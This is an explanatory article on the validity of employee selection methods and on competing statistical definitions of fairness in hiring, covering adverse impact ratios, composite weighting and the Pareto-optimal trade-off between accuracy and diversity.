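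Sackett and colleagues accept that cognitive ability may predict technical skill and success in training better than it predicts overall ratings. They suggest that hands-on tests measure what people can do when they try their hardest for a short time, while ratings reflect what they usually do. Both matter, but their relative importance depends on the job. An employer hiring people to repair radar equipment might reasonably care more about best performance, while one hiring care workers might care more about usual performance. The gap between 0.49 and 0.27 is larger than most of the disagreement over range restriction, so the choice of what to predict can matter more than the choice of how to correct for range restriction.

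*A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), a meta-analysis that Sackett also worked on, used 153 samples from this century and found an even lower corrected validity, 0.22. One possible reason is that fewer people now work in manufacturing and more work in teams, so supervisors give more weight to things like cooperation. But Cucina and Hayes point out that jobs have also become more complex, which should have made reasoning more important. Ones and Viswesvaran suspected that the data over-represented studies by people promoting rival methods. Sackett and colleagues checked and found that validity was much the same in studies that set out to show a rival method's added value as in the others. It was also much the same in unpublished studies from consultants.

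Six of the critics have since co-written *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025), which supports the continued use of these tests in hiring and admissions. For an employer predicting supervisors' ratings, a validity between 0.2 and 0.4 seems a sensible working assumption, while 0.51 seems too high. An employer that cares mainly about technical skill should expect a higher figure.

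The revised ranking of structured interviews also calls for some caution. Interviewers and supervisors both form impressions of people, and both may favour confident talkers or people from backgrounds like their own. Part of the 0.42 could reflect these shared preferences, which are less likely to raise the figure for a cognitive ability test.

### What a validity of 0.3 or 0.4 is worth

Oh and Le argue that a method's benefit to an employer is proportional to its validity. If two methods cost the same to use, one with a validity of 0.4 is therefore worth twice as much as one with 0.2. People often square the validity to get the share of variation in performance that a method explains, but Oh and Le argue that this is misleading. Squaring would suggest that the first method is worth four times as much as the second. It also turns a validity of 0.3 into 9%, which makes the method sound almost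 useless.

The calculation is simple if scores and performance follow bell curves:

average gain in performance = validity × average score of those hired

When an employer hires the top 10% of applicants on a test, their average score is about 1.75 standard deviations above the applicant average. If the test's validity is 0.3, their job performance will average 0.53 standard deviations above that of applicants hired at random. With a validity of 0.4, the gain is 0.70 standard deviations. If a standard deviation of performance in a job is worth $20,000 a year, these gains are worth about $10,500 and $14,000 per hire per year.

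That is a lot of money for a large employer, but the method will still be wrong about many individuals. At a validity of 0.4, about 37% of applicants who score in the bottom half would have performed in the top half. A rejected applicant therefore has good reason to doubt that the employer has learned much about them.

Cost and volume also matter. Kulikowski points out that a company can buy a cognitive ability test off the shelf, whereas a good structured interview takes time, money and skill to develop. Nobody is going to interview thousands of applicants for one position. Some cheaper method has to come first, and the best interview in the world can't help someone who has already been screened out. (Employers can also combine methods into a composite, which usually predicts better than any one of them.)

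### Games and recorded interviews

Vendors have promoted online games and automatically scored video interviews as a way to get the benefits of good tests and interviews at high volume, but there is much less evidence about whether these newer tools work. When Sackett and colleagues published their revised figures, many readers asked how the newer tools compared. The researchers replied in 2023 that they were eager to know too, and were still waiting for validity research to accumulate.

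It would be a mistake to assume that a game is as valid as the test it resembles, or that a video interview matches the 0.42 average for structured interviews. Validity already varies widely among structured interviews. SIOP, the professional society for psychologists who study work, calls for research on how to design and score them for high validity, and says digital interviews and AI scoring make this research more urgent.

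In independent research, Louis Hickman and colleagues tested models that infer personality from recorded mock interviews. The models did better when trained on interviewers' judgements of personality than on people's descriptions of themselves, and their scores predicted some academic outcomes. This suggests that the recordings contain useful information, but it doesn't show how well the scores would predict job performance.

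Employers using game-based tests need to know what the vendor has measured. The pymetrics models learned to tell a client's employees from outsiders, which is not the same as predicting performance. A validation study would have to compare game scores with job performance, preferably for people whose data was not used to train the model, because a model can score well on its training data by memorising quirks of those people.

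Range restriction is a bigger problem for these tools than for many older ones. If an employer has used a game to reject applicants for years, the people it hired will have fairly similar game scores. The same can happen when a new game measures the same ability as the test it replaces. A correction may then be justified, but a buyer should ask for the raw correlation, both corrections and the spread of scores among applicants. In the call centre example, a vendor could truthfully advertise a validity of 0.49 from a raw correlation of 0.25.

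HireVue, one of the largest vendors of recorded interviews, used to score applicants partly on their facial movements. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, filed a complaint about the company with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing faces. It said its research had found that visual analysis added little to what its software could learn from applicants' words. This is fairly believable, because a company has no obvious reason to understate the value of its own product. But the finding was the vendor's own, and it came after the software had scored many applicants on their faces.

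## Choose what fairness between groups means

An employer that wants a fair screening model has to decide which applicants to treat alike. They could be people with the same score, people who would do equally well at the job, or whole groups. Psychologists began turning these ideas into formulas in the 1960s, after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 raised the question of whether employment tests were discriminatory. The formulas often lead to different hires.

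Suppose an employer has 90 jobs to fill and 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. The employer's test gives each applicant a high or low score. In both groups, 80% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers would succeed at the job. Group A has 60 high scorers and group B has 30.

So A has 56 able applicants, meaning people who would succeed (48 high scorers and 8 low scorers), and B has 38 (24 and 14). The employer knows roughly how many there are, but not who they are.

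If the employer hires all 90 high scorers, it can expect 72 successes, the most possible with this test, and the impact ratio is 0.5. To raise the ratio while still filling 90 jobs, the employer has to replace high scorers from A with low scorers from B, and each swap reduces the expected number of successes by 0.6. The table shows the hires under each definition, assuming the employer takes the highest scorers within each group.

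| Rule | Hired from A and B | Impact ratio | Expected successes | Able applicants hired, A and B | Hires who succeed, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score, same treatment | 60 and 30 | 0.50 | 72 | 86% and 63% | 80% and 80% |
| Thorndike's constant ratio | 54 and 36 | 0.67 | 68 | 77% and 66% | 80% and 70% |
| Four-fifths rule | 50 and 40 | 0.80 | 66 | 71% and 68% | 80% and 65% |
| Equal selection of the able | 48 and 42 | 0.88 | 65 | 69% and 69% | 80% and 63% |
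| Equal selection rates | 45 and 45 | 1.00 | 63 | 64% and 71% | 80% and 60% |

### Treating people with the same score alike

The simplest rule is to ignore group membership. If X is everything the model knows about an applicant's qualifications, then

decision = f(X), where X leaves out the applicant's group

The moral case is that nobody should win or lose a job because of a category they were born into, and that individuals aren't responsible for their group's average. This view has had a lot of political support. In the 1980s, opponents of group-based hiring policies called them "reverse discrimination" (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018, *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*).

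Hardt, Price and Srebro argue in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) that ignoring group membership is ineffective because other features reveal it. Amazon's recruiting models, for example, did not need a field for gender to penalise graduates of women's colleges. A defender of ignoring group membership can reply that a feature's connection with gender doesn't matter if the feature is also relevant to the work. That is a good defence of using a coding test, but not of penalising applicants for attending a women's college.

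A model that ignores group membership can also be consistently wrong about one group. T. Anne Cleary, who worked for the Educational Testing Service, proposed a check for this. Under the definition that Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, used, and that a 1968 journal article made well known, a test is biased if its predictions for a group are consistently too high or too low. For every score s, fairness therefore requires that

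average performance given score s is the same in A and B

Calibration is the equivalent for an outcome that someone either achieves or doesn't:

P(success given score s) is the same in A and B

P means the probability, or the share of people. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) uses a slightly stricter version, which also requires, for example, that 80% of people who score 0.8 succeed. The test in the example is calibrated, so hiring all the high scorers satisfies Cleary's rule.

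People who think employers should hire on merit tend to favour this approach. The psychologist Robert Guion wrote in 1966 that unfair discrimination occurs when people with equal chances of succeeding at a job have unequal chances of getting it. An employer that passes over the candidate more likely to succeed wrongs that person and may also harm customers and colleagues. Kleinberg and colleagues add the practical point that if a score of 0.8 means something different for each group, whoever uses the scores has an incentive to treat the groups differently.

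Cleary's rule can conflict with ignoring group membership. If the same score predicts different performance in groups A and B, the employer needs a separate equation for each group to predict accurately, and so must know each applicant's group.

In *Bias in Selection*, Cole points out a more serious problem, that these rules penalise a group whose performance the test predicts poorly. Suppose the test in the example gave no information about which people in B would succeed. The best prediction for each of them would be a 38% chance of success, which would be perfectly calibrated. An employer with 60 jobs would give them all to high scorers in A, and none of the 38 able applicants in B would be hired. Someone who favours merit can answer that the employer should find a better test rather than hire people on a guess, but the applicants have no control over which test the employer uses.

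### Giving able applicants the same chance

Robert Thorndike proposed in 1971 that employers should hire from each group in proportion to the number of people in it who could do the job:

P(hired) / P(able) is the same in A and B

B has 40% of the able applicants in the example, so it would get 40% of the jobs. This seems reasonable, but the formula only concerns totals, so an employer could satisfy it by choosing carefully from A and at random from B. Thorndike had in mind a separate pass mark for each group, which would prevent this, but able people in B would still be less likely to get a job than those in A (66% compared with 77%).

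Cole's rule, published in a journal in 1973, equalises those chances directly:

P(hired given able) is the same in A and B

Someone who could do the job shouldn't have a worse chance of getting it because of their group. Hardt and colleagues reached the same rule in 2016 and called it equal opportunity. They argue that it moves the burden of poor prediction from the disadvantaged group to the employer, who can improve prediction by collecting better data. Their stricter version, equalised odds, also requires that people who would fail have the same chance of being hired in each group. If the employer hires all the high scorers, 27% of the people in A who would fail get a job, compared with 10% of those in B.

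A's high scorers have an obvious complaint against Cole's rule. To satisfy the rule, the employer turns away 12 of them, each with an 80% chance of success, and hires 12 more people from B, each with a 20% chance. It does this to help able applicants whom it can't identify, and most of the extra hires will fail. Failing at a job can harm the employee as well as the employer.

Cole argued that the loss from her rule is usually modest, while selecting only on predictions can be very harsh. She worked through five hypothetical cases with 500 applicants for 100 places. In one, selecting the people with the best predictions admitted nobody from the minority group, although 16% of them could have succeeded. Her rule admitted 17% of them, and the share of selected applicants who would succeed fell from 81% to 75%. (In the example above it falls from 80% to 72%.) She thought applicants' rights should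 usually come first unless the consequences of a failure are too serious, especially at public institutions. By that reasoning, the rule suits a call centre better than an airline hiring pilots.

Cole's rule also depends on the employer's records of who succeeded, as Cleary's and Thorndike's do, so biased ratings distort all three.

### Giving groups the same selection rate

Equal selection rates, which computer scientists call demographic or statistical parity, require no performance records at all:

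P(hired) is the same in A and B

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers statistical parity well suited to employment, where hiring in equal proportions across groups may be desirable or legally required. The four-fifths rule is a looser version of statistical parity.

The main argument for equal selection rates is corrective justice. If group B has half as many high scorers because its members went to worse schools and employers once refused to hire them, then hiring by score prolongs the effects of that injustice. Members who are turned down also miss out on experience, which will count against them when they next apply. In 1976 the psychologists Melvin Novick and Nancy Petersen recognised "high social utility in equalizing opportunity and reducing disadvantage", though they did not think group parity was a workable way to achieve it. The US Employment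 Service moved partway towards equal rates in 1981, when it began ranking test-takers only against others from their own ethnic group. Congress banned the practice in 1991.

Hardt and colleagues object to the rule for two reasons. An employer can satisfy it by hiring qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, which could easily happen by accident if the employer has little data on the second group. The rule also forbids perfect prediction whenever the groups differ in how many people would succeed. An employer who knew exactly who would succeed would hire 56 people from A and 38 from B, an impact ratio of 0.68, and would fail even the four-fifths rule.

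A supporter of corrective justice can accept that result because they think the difference between 56 and 38 is what needs correcting. Choosing the best applicants within each group also deals with the first objection. It is harder to say why A's rejected applicants should miss out on jobs when they did not run the schools, and the people hired from B may not be those who suffered most. But if every employer says that someone else caused the problem, it may never get fixed. The argument for equal rates seems stronger when the employer or its industry excluded members of B, or when training can make up for missing experience, and weaker when mistakes would endanger other people.

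### Whether tests predict equally well for each group

Researchers have tested Cleary's rule more than any other. A single pass mark disadvantages a group whose members do better at work than their test scores predict, and favours a group whose members do worse than predicted.

Cleary compared the SAT scores and college grades of Black and White students. At two colleges in the eastern US, the way scores predicted grades did not differ significantly between the groups. At a third, in the southwest, the SAT overpredicted Black students' grades. Most research on employment tests reached similar conclusions, and by 2010 psychologists generally considered it settled that tests either predict equally well for minorities or overpredict their performance.

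Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce challenged this in their 2010 paper *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing*. They ran nearly 16 billion simulated studies and found that the standard statistical procedure is unreliable. It tends to miss real differences between groups in how strongly scores relate to performance, and it can find overprediction where none exists.

Small samples are a large part of why studies can miss differences between groups' prediction lines. In several reviews of validation studies, the typical sample was around 100 people. Aguinis and colleagues calculated that even a study of 17,020 White and 1,212 Black employees, with observed validities of 0.15 and 0.10 respectively, had only about a 10% chance of detecting a difference in the lines' slopes. For an 80% chance, the researchers would have needed about 90,000 White and 32,000 Black employees, as well as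 much more reliable ratings. Failing to detect a difference is therefore weak evidence that none exists, but it doesn't show that tests underpredict minority performance.

Noise in the test can also cause overprediction. Suppose people of equal ability perform equally well at work in both groups, but B's average ability is lower. Among people with the same high score, those from B are more likely to have been lucky, so on average they will do slightly worse at work. The test then overpredicts B's performance, even though neither the questions nor the employer favoured anyone.

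Berry and Zhao (2015), in *Addressing Criticisms of Existing Predictive Bias Research*, took up these criticisms and concluded that cognitive ability tests still overpredict Black employees' job performance. A rough calculation shows why the answer is sensitive to the statistics. If a test predicts equally well for both groups, then

performance gap = validity × score gap

With the revised validity of 0.31 and a Black–White score gap of 0.79, the test predicts a performance gap of 0.24. McKay and McDaniel's measured gap was 0.27 on average and 0.35 for overall performance, so the test overpredicts slightly. With the old validity of 0.51 the predicted gap would be 0.40, and the test would appear to underpredict. (A correction for range restriction would usually raise the estimated performance gap too, so using the higher validity alone exaggerates the change.)

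The dispute over Hispanic applicants is partly about these corrections. A 2020 meta-analysis led by Christopher Berry, with data on 9,917 Hispanic and 74,428 White people, concluded that cognitive tests often underpredict Hispanic performance, according to Aguinis and Culpepper's *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing*. In *Challenging Conclusions About Predictive Bias Against Hispanic Test Takers in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and Berry (2021) used 119 studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery that each reported the score gap, the performance gap and the validity. They found that the tests overpredicted Hispanic performance under some corrections. Berry worked on both papers, so the different findings are unlikely to come from opposing camps interpreting the data to suit themselves.

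Averages can also hide differences between workplaces. *Underprediction of performance for US minorities using cognitive ability measures* reports a study of 972 employees of a garment manufacturer that used objective measures of performance. Test scores were more closely related to performance among Black employees than among White ones, and a common pass mark would have underpredicted Black applicants' performance. The study covers only one company, but it is a useful counterexample because the result did not depend on supervisors' opinions. If supervisors underrate Black employees, a test that correctly predicts their actual performance will appear to overpredict it.

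Many of the largest studies use data from colleges. Aguinis and Culpepper analysed records of about 30,000 Black and 304,000 White students and found that the groups' prediction lines differed in both height and slope. An earlier analysis of the same data found that these differences varied from college to college. Other researchers maintain that the bias is small and consists of overprediction.

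The best guess is that cognitive ability tests slightly overpredict the measured performance of Black applicants in the US, on average. The evidence on Hispanic applicants is less settled. Neither result is much evidence about a model that scores résumés or games. Few employers have enough staff to check their own models reliably.

### Why an employer can't satisfy every definition

Even a test that predicts equally well for everyone can't satisfy all the definitions at once. Kleinberg and colleagues considered three conditions:

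- Scores are calibrated in each group.
- Able people have the same average score in each group.
- People who would fail have the same average score in each group.

They proved that a score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have the same share of able people, known as equal base rates. The numbers in the example show why. If scores are calibrated, the scores in a group must add up to the number of able people in it. Let x be the average score of able applicants and y the average score of the rest. If both averages are the same in A and B, then

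56x + 44y = 56

38x + 62y = 38

The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, so every able person gets a perfect score and everyone else gets zero. With the actual test's scores of 0.8 and 0.2, able applicants average 0.71 in group A and 0.58 in group B.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, including a human recruiter's judgement.

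Chouldechova proved a related result about yes-or-no decisions. She was writing about COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to be labelled high risk. The company that made COMPAS replied that a high-risk label meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both were right. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended, and with unequal base rates the two kinds of fairness conflict. In hiring terms, her formula is

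F = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × T

where p is the share of a group's applicants who are able, v is the share of its hires who succeed, T is the share of its able applicants who get hired, and F is the share of its other applicants who get hired. If p differs between two groups, they can't have the same v, the same T and the same F, unless v is 1 and nobody hired ever fails.

If the employer hires all the high scorers, the share of hires who succeed (v) is 80% in both groups. But the groups then differ in the share of applicants who would succeed that is hired (T) and the share who would fail that is hired (F). Hiring 48 people from A and 39 from B makes T about 68% and F about 22% in both groups, but then 80% of the hires from A succeed and only 66% of those from B.

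The formula does allow two of the three to be equal. If the employer had only 74 jobs, it could hire 44 high scorers from A and all 30 from B. In each group, 80% of hires would then succeed and 63% of able applicants would get a job. This satisfies Cole's rule without reducing the expected number of successes, because there are more high scorers than jobs. But every high scorer in B would get a job while 16 of those in A would not, so people with the same score would have different chances of being hired.

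Psychologists had found much of this by the 1970s. Richard Darlington, whose work Hutchinson and Mitchell describe, rewrote the definitions in 1971 as rules about correlations. Suppose group membership has a correlation of 0.2 with job performance, and the test has a validity of 0.4. The definitions then allow quite different correlations between group membership and test scores:

| Definition | Rule | Correlation allowed | Score gap (d) if groups are the same size |
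|---|---|---|---|
| Cleary | 0.2 / 0.4 | 0.50 | 1.15 |
| Thorndike | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Close to Cole's | 0.2 × 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| No group difference in scores | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Cleary's rule allows a larger score gap the less valid the test is. Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions agree only when the test predicts perfectly or when group membership is unrelated to performance. Kleinberg and colleagues found the same two exceptions for their own conditions 45 years later. Thorndike's definition lies between the others, but Darlington warned that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody".

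Darlington proposed giving up the search for a neutral definition. The employer would instead state a number, k, for how much extra performance from a majority applicant it considered equal in value to hiring a minority applicant. In the example, an employer would have to value a hire from B at 0.6 of a success or more to choose a low scorer from B over a high scorer from A. Others reached similar conclusions, including the psychologist Robert Linn, who wrote in 1976 that the definitions had values built into them and that people needed to deal with those values explicitly.

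That year the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted an issue to fair selection, and then research on formal definitions mostly stopped. Hutchinson and Mitchell think this was partly because nobody could say when one definition was preferable to another. Cole wrote in 2001 that the field had never agreed on how to determine whether a test is fair.

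## Calculate how much accuracy and equal outcomes conflict

Darlington wanted employers to state how much performance they would give up to hire someone from a minority group. Few employers could name a sensible figure without knowing how much accuracy they would lose by making outcomes more equal. Most would probably give up 1% of their accuracy for a much more even shortlist, but would not give up half. The loss depends on the selection methods, how the employer combines them and how many people it rejects. An employer can estimate it before anyone applies.

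### From a score gap to an impact ratio

Suppose that scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, and that everyone faces the same pass mark. Then

impact ratio = A(c + d) / A(c)

Here c is the pass mark, measured in standard deviations above the majority group's average, and d is the gap between the groups. A(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies more than x standard deviations above its average.

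If 20% of majority applicants pass, c is 0.84. If d is 0.5, minority applicants have to score 1.34 standard deviations above their own group's average to pass, and 9% of them do. The impact ratio is 9/20, or 0.45. The table shows the ratio for other gaps and pass rates.

| Gap (d) | 90% of majority pass | 50% pass | 20% pass | 5% pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
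| 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 1.0 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Raising the pass mark worsens the ratio because it excludes the lower passing scores, where minority applicants make up a larger share. If two groups of equal size have a d of 0.5, there are 88 minority applicants for every 100 majority applicants at the majority's average score, but only 32 for every 100 two standard deviations higher.

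Sackett, De Corte and Lievens (2009), in *Decision aids for addressing the validity-adverse impact trade-off*, provide a fuller table and note that a method with a d above 0.5 will break the four-fifths rule unless the employer passes nearly everyone, typically 90% or more. Even then, the ratio of pass rates can make the disparity look smaller than it is. With a d of 1.0 and 90% of the majority passing, the ratio is 0.68, but the employer rejects 39% of the minority compared with 10% of the majority.

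These are expected ratios, and the actual ratio in one round of hiring can be quite different. Sackett and colleagues give the example of an employer that hires 30 people from 240 majority and 60 minority applicants. The ratio is exactly 0.80 if it hires five minority applicants and 0.62 if it hires four. With no gap in scores, the ratio would still fall below 0.8 about 24% of the time. With a d of 0.5, it would reach 0.8 about 11% of the time. An employer that plans for a ratio of 0.8 will therefore often miss it by chance.

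### Combining methods

Most employers use more than one selection method, so they need to know the gap on the combined score, which can be larger than the average of the separate gaps. If an employer gives equal weight to a test with a d of 1.0 and an unrelated one with a d of 0, the combined d is 0.71 rather than 0.5. People who score high on one test often get an ordinary score on the other, so total scores are less spread out than they would be if the same people scored high on both, and the same gap is larger relative to that spread. Adding a third, fourth and fifth unrelated measure with no gap reduces d to 0.58, 0.50 and 0.45, so each addition reduces the gap less than the one before.

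For two methods with weights w₁ and w₂, the formulas are

composite validity = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂) / S

composite d = (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂) / S

S = √(w₁² + w₂² + 2w₁w₂r)

where v₁ and v₂ are the validities, d₁ and d₂ are the gaps, and r is the correlation between the two sets of scores. S measures how widely the combined scores spread. Because S appears in both formulas, combining two methods that have little to do with each other tends to increase accuracy and the group gap together.

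Suppose an employer uses a cognitive ability test and a structured interview whose scores have a correlation of 0.20. In the revised estimates from Sackett and colleagues, the test has a validity of 0.31 and a Black–White d of 0.79, and the interview has a validity of 0.42 and a d of 0.23. With equal weights, S is √(1 + 1 + 0.4), or 1.55. The composite's validity is (0.31 + 0.42) / 1.55, or 0.47, and its d is (0.79 + 0.23) / 1.55, or 0.66. The table assumes that 20 of every 100 White applicants pass.

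| Weights (test to interview) | Validity | d | Black applicants passing per 100 | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test alone | 0.31 | 0.79 | 5 | 0.26 |
| Equal | 0.47 | 0.66 | 7 | 0.33 |
| Most accurate (about 1 to 1.6) | 0.48 | 0.57 | 8 | 0.40 |
| 1 to 3 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Interview alone | 0.42 | 0.23 | 14 | 0.71 |

Equal weighting is a bad choice here, even for employers who adopted it to help diversity, because the most accurate weights do better on both goals. When psychologists thought that cognitive ability tests were the best predictors, the most accurate weights usually favored the test so heavily that switching to equal weights reduced its influence. With the revised validities, equal weights can give the test more influence than the most accurate weights do.

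Once the employer uses the most accurate weights, it can raise the ratio further only by giving up accuracy, and each further increase costs more. Suppose again that a standard deviation of performance is worth $20,000 a year and that the employer hires the top 20% of applicants. Moving from the most accurate weights to weights of 1 to 3 costs about $280 per hire per year and raises the ratio by 0.10. Moving from there to the interview alone costs about another $1,400 and raises the ratio by 0.21, which is about $650 for each 0.1.

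None of these options reaches a ratio of 0.8. With the interview alone, the employer would have to pass about 44% of White applicants to reach it. The other way to reach it with these two methods is to give the test a weight of −0.1 for every 1 on the interview, which would produce a ratio of 0.80 and a validity of 0.39. But this would lower applicants' scores for reasoning well, and few applicants of any group would think that fair. A program designed only to reach 0.8 with the least loss of accuracy would select this option, so someone has to exclude it.

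The assumed correlation of 0.20 matters less than the other inputs. With a correlation of 0.31, which Sackett, De Corte and Lievens used, the most accurate weights would give a validity of 0.46 and a ratio of 0.43.

### Using methods in stages

Employers with many applicants usually apply one selection method first and another to those who pass. In their 2009 chapter, Sackett and colleagues compared such sequences using four methods: a cognitive ability test, a life-history questionnaire, a structured interview and a conscientiousness questionnaire. They used older validity estimates, including 0.51 for the ability test. In each case the employer hired a quarter of applicants.

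The ratio was 0.39 when the employer started with the interview and conscientiousness questionnaire, even though these have the smaller gaps. It was better in the reverse order, at 0.45, with almost the same average performance. The reverse order is also convenient, because tests and questionnaires are cheaper than interviews and an employer would rather use them first. But according to the chapter, the best order depends on the methods and the applicants.

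Using all four scores at once, with the most accurate weights, gave better performance than any two-stage version. An employer that ignores the first-stage scores in the final decision discards useful information it already has.

Employers could also keep the ability test but set a very low pass mark. If 90% of White applicants pass, the ratio for a test with a d of 0.79 is close to 0.8. But using the test this way improves performance very little. With a validity of 0.31, hiring the top 20% of applicants on the test raises average performance by 0.43 standard deviations, while removing only the bottom 10% raises it by 0.06.

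### The Pareto method

Psychologists used to look for better weights by trial and error. In 1996, for example, Elaine Pulakos and Neal Schmitt compared the difference between groups on a verbal ability test (d = 1.03) with the difference on a combination of that test and three other methods (0.63) and on the other three alone (0.23). Dropping the test greatly reduced the difference, but the comparison didn't show whether other weights would have been better.

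De Corte, Lievens and Sackett (2007), in *Combining predictors to achieve optimal trade-offs between selection quality and adverse impact*, replaced the guesswork with a calculation. They call a set of weights Pareto-optimal, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, if no other set does better on one goal without doing worse on the other. Equal weights in the example above are not Pareto-optimal, but the most accurate weights are. The method works as follows:

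1. Collect the validity and d of each selection method, the correlations between them, the share of applicants the employer will hire and the share who belong to each group. These can come from the employer's own validation study or from published research.
2. Find the weights that give the highest average performance, ignoring the impact ratio.
3. Find the weights that give the highest impact ratio, ignoring performance.
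4. Draw a line between these two results and mark evenly spaced points along it. From each point, have a computer search for weights that improve both goals until it can go no further.
5. Plot the results as a curve and let the employer choose a point on it.

The calculation assumes that scores follow a bell curve, with the same spread and correlations in each group. The employer can also limit the weights, for instance by ruling out negative ones.

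De Corte and colleagues tried the approach on four selection methods, with a quarter of applicants Black, three quarters White, and 15% of all applicants hired. Their measure of performance gave core job tasks three times the weight of wider contributions. The table shows six of their 21 points. Performance is the average among those hired, in standard deviations above the applicant average.

| Impact ratio | Performance | Ability test weight | Interview weight | Conscientiousness weight | Life-history weight |
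|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The first improvements sacrifice little performance. Giving up 5% of the performance gain raises the ratio from 0.30 to 0.48, which means about 21 Black hires instead of 14 with 1,000 applicants. Reaching 0.80 would mean about 32 but would require giving up 40% of the gain, because the employer would have to rely mostly on a questionnaire that doesn't predict performance very well.

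Most possible weights give results below the curve. At a ratio of 0.48, the worst weights give a performance of 0.52 instead of 0.74. At a performance of 0.66, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.65. So an employer with poor diversity or weak performance can't assume that this was necessary to do well on the other measure, because it may have chosen poor weights.

Each point on the curve also implies a price for a higher impact ratio, like λ in the shortlist formula. De Corte and colleagues calculated the weight of each goal at each point. At an impact ratio of 0.48, the ratio has a weight of 0.24 and performance has 0.76. An employer that chooses this point acts as if raising the ratio by 0.1 were worth about 0.03 standard deviations of average performance, or $630 per hire per year at $20,000 per standard deviation. At a ratio of 0.80, the weights are 0.62 and 0.38, and the implied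 price of the same increase is about $3,300. Many employers that aim for 0.80 because of the four-fifths rule have probably never considered whether the increase is worth that much to them.

One could instead ask the employer at the start how much expected performance it would give up for a higher impact ratio, then calculate the best weights from the answer. De Corte and colleagues argue against this because people find it hard to choose such a number before they have seen the options. That seems right, since a manager may have no opinion on how much a 0.1 increase in the impact ratio is worth, but could compare 14 Black hires with 21 and consider the expected loss in performance.

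The inputs are always uncertain, so De Corte and colleagues also checked what happens when they are wrong. They randomly varied each validity, gap and correlation by up to half its value in either direction, then compared the Pareto-optimal weights with weights that were worse on both goals under the original inputs. The Pareto-optimal weights were still better on both goals in 61% to 70% of comparisons, and worse on both in no more than 3%. In the rest, each set of weights was better on one goal. This supports using the Pareto-optimal weights, but the ratio and performance the employer actually gets could still differ a lot from the forecast.

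### What it costs to drop cognitive ability tests

In the example above, the ability test is the first method to lose its weight. Employers used to think that dropping it would make their hiring much less accurate. The revised validities considerably change the estimated loss of accuracy, although critics dispute these validities.

The 1998 estimates gave the test and interview described earlier a validity of 0.51 each, and dropping the test would have reduced validity from 0.66 to 0.51. With the revised estimates, dropping the test reduces validity from 0.48 to 0.42. With the estimate of 0.22 for ability tests from studies done this century, validity falls only from 0.44 to 0.42.

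Sackett, Zhang and colleagues did a similar calculation in 2023 for a composite of six methods. They added integrity tests and situational judgement tests, which ask how applicants would handle problems at work, to the four methods in the Pareto example. Removing the ability test reduced validity from 0.66 to 0.46 on the old estimates, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 on the new ones. They also found that, among composites with the same number of methods, those with an ability test were on average no more valid than those without.

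*Insights From an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix* (2024), by Berry and colleagues, builds on this work and concludes that excluding ability tests generally has little or no effect on validity but substantially reduces adverse impact. They think the debate about accuracy and diversity should move on to other selection methods.

This conclusion is strongest for an employer that can replace the test. Removing a method without replacing it reduces accuracy a little, as the fall from 0.61 to 0.56 shows. The replacement may take longer to set up than an off-the-shelf ability test, since a good life-history questionnaire needs a large validation study. Ability tests also remain valuable for jobs with long and expensive training, as Sackett and colleagues accept. Kulikowski and colleagues, who defend the tests, would presumably expect a larger loss from dropping them in other jobs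 too.

Berry and colleagues find that an employer still has to give up some validity to reach a ratio of 0.80, though less than people used to think, and the amount can depend on small details. Suppose the employer replaces the ability test with a conscientiousness questionnaire that has a validity of 0.19 and a correlation of 0.12 with the interview. On the revised figures, Black applicants score slightly higher than White applicants on such questionnaires (d = −0.07). If 20% of White applicants pass, weights of 5 for the interview and 3 for the questionnaire give a ratio of 0.80 and a validity of 0.44, slightly below the 0.48 available from the test and interview.

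But De Corte and colleagues' 2007 example used a d of 0.09 for conscientiousness, with White applicants scoring slightly higher. With that figure, the employer would need weights of 1 to 3 to reach 0.80, and the validity would be 0.30. A difference of 0.16 in one estimated gap changes the loss of validity from modest to severe, even though few people would think of the conscientiousness questionnaire as the main problem. An employer should measure the gaps among its own applicants if it has enough of them, and be suspicious of precise estimates of how much validity it must give up for equal outcomes.

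Researchers are also studying which measures to use and how to weight them. In *More than g* (2014), Wee, Newman and Joseph recommend weighting the parts of a cognitive ability test differently, since group gaps vary between them. This can make hiring more diverse than equal weighting does, with no loss of expected performance. In *Reducing Adverse Impact by Hiring on Vocational Interests* (2025), Wee, Newman and colleagues apply the Pareto method to measures of the kinds of work people like. Interests have an average revised validity of 0.24, but their validity varies so much between settings that an employer would need to check it for its own jobs.

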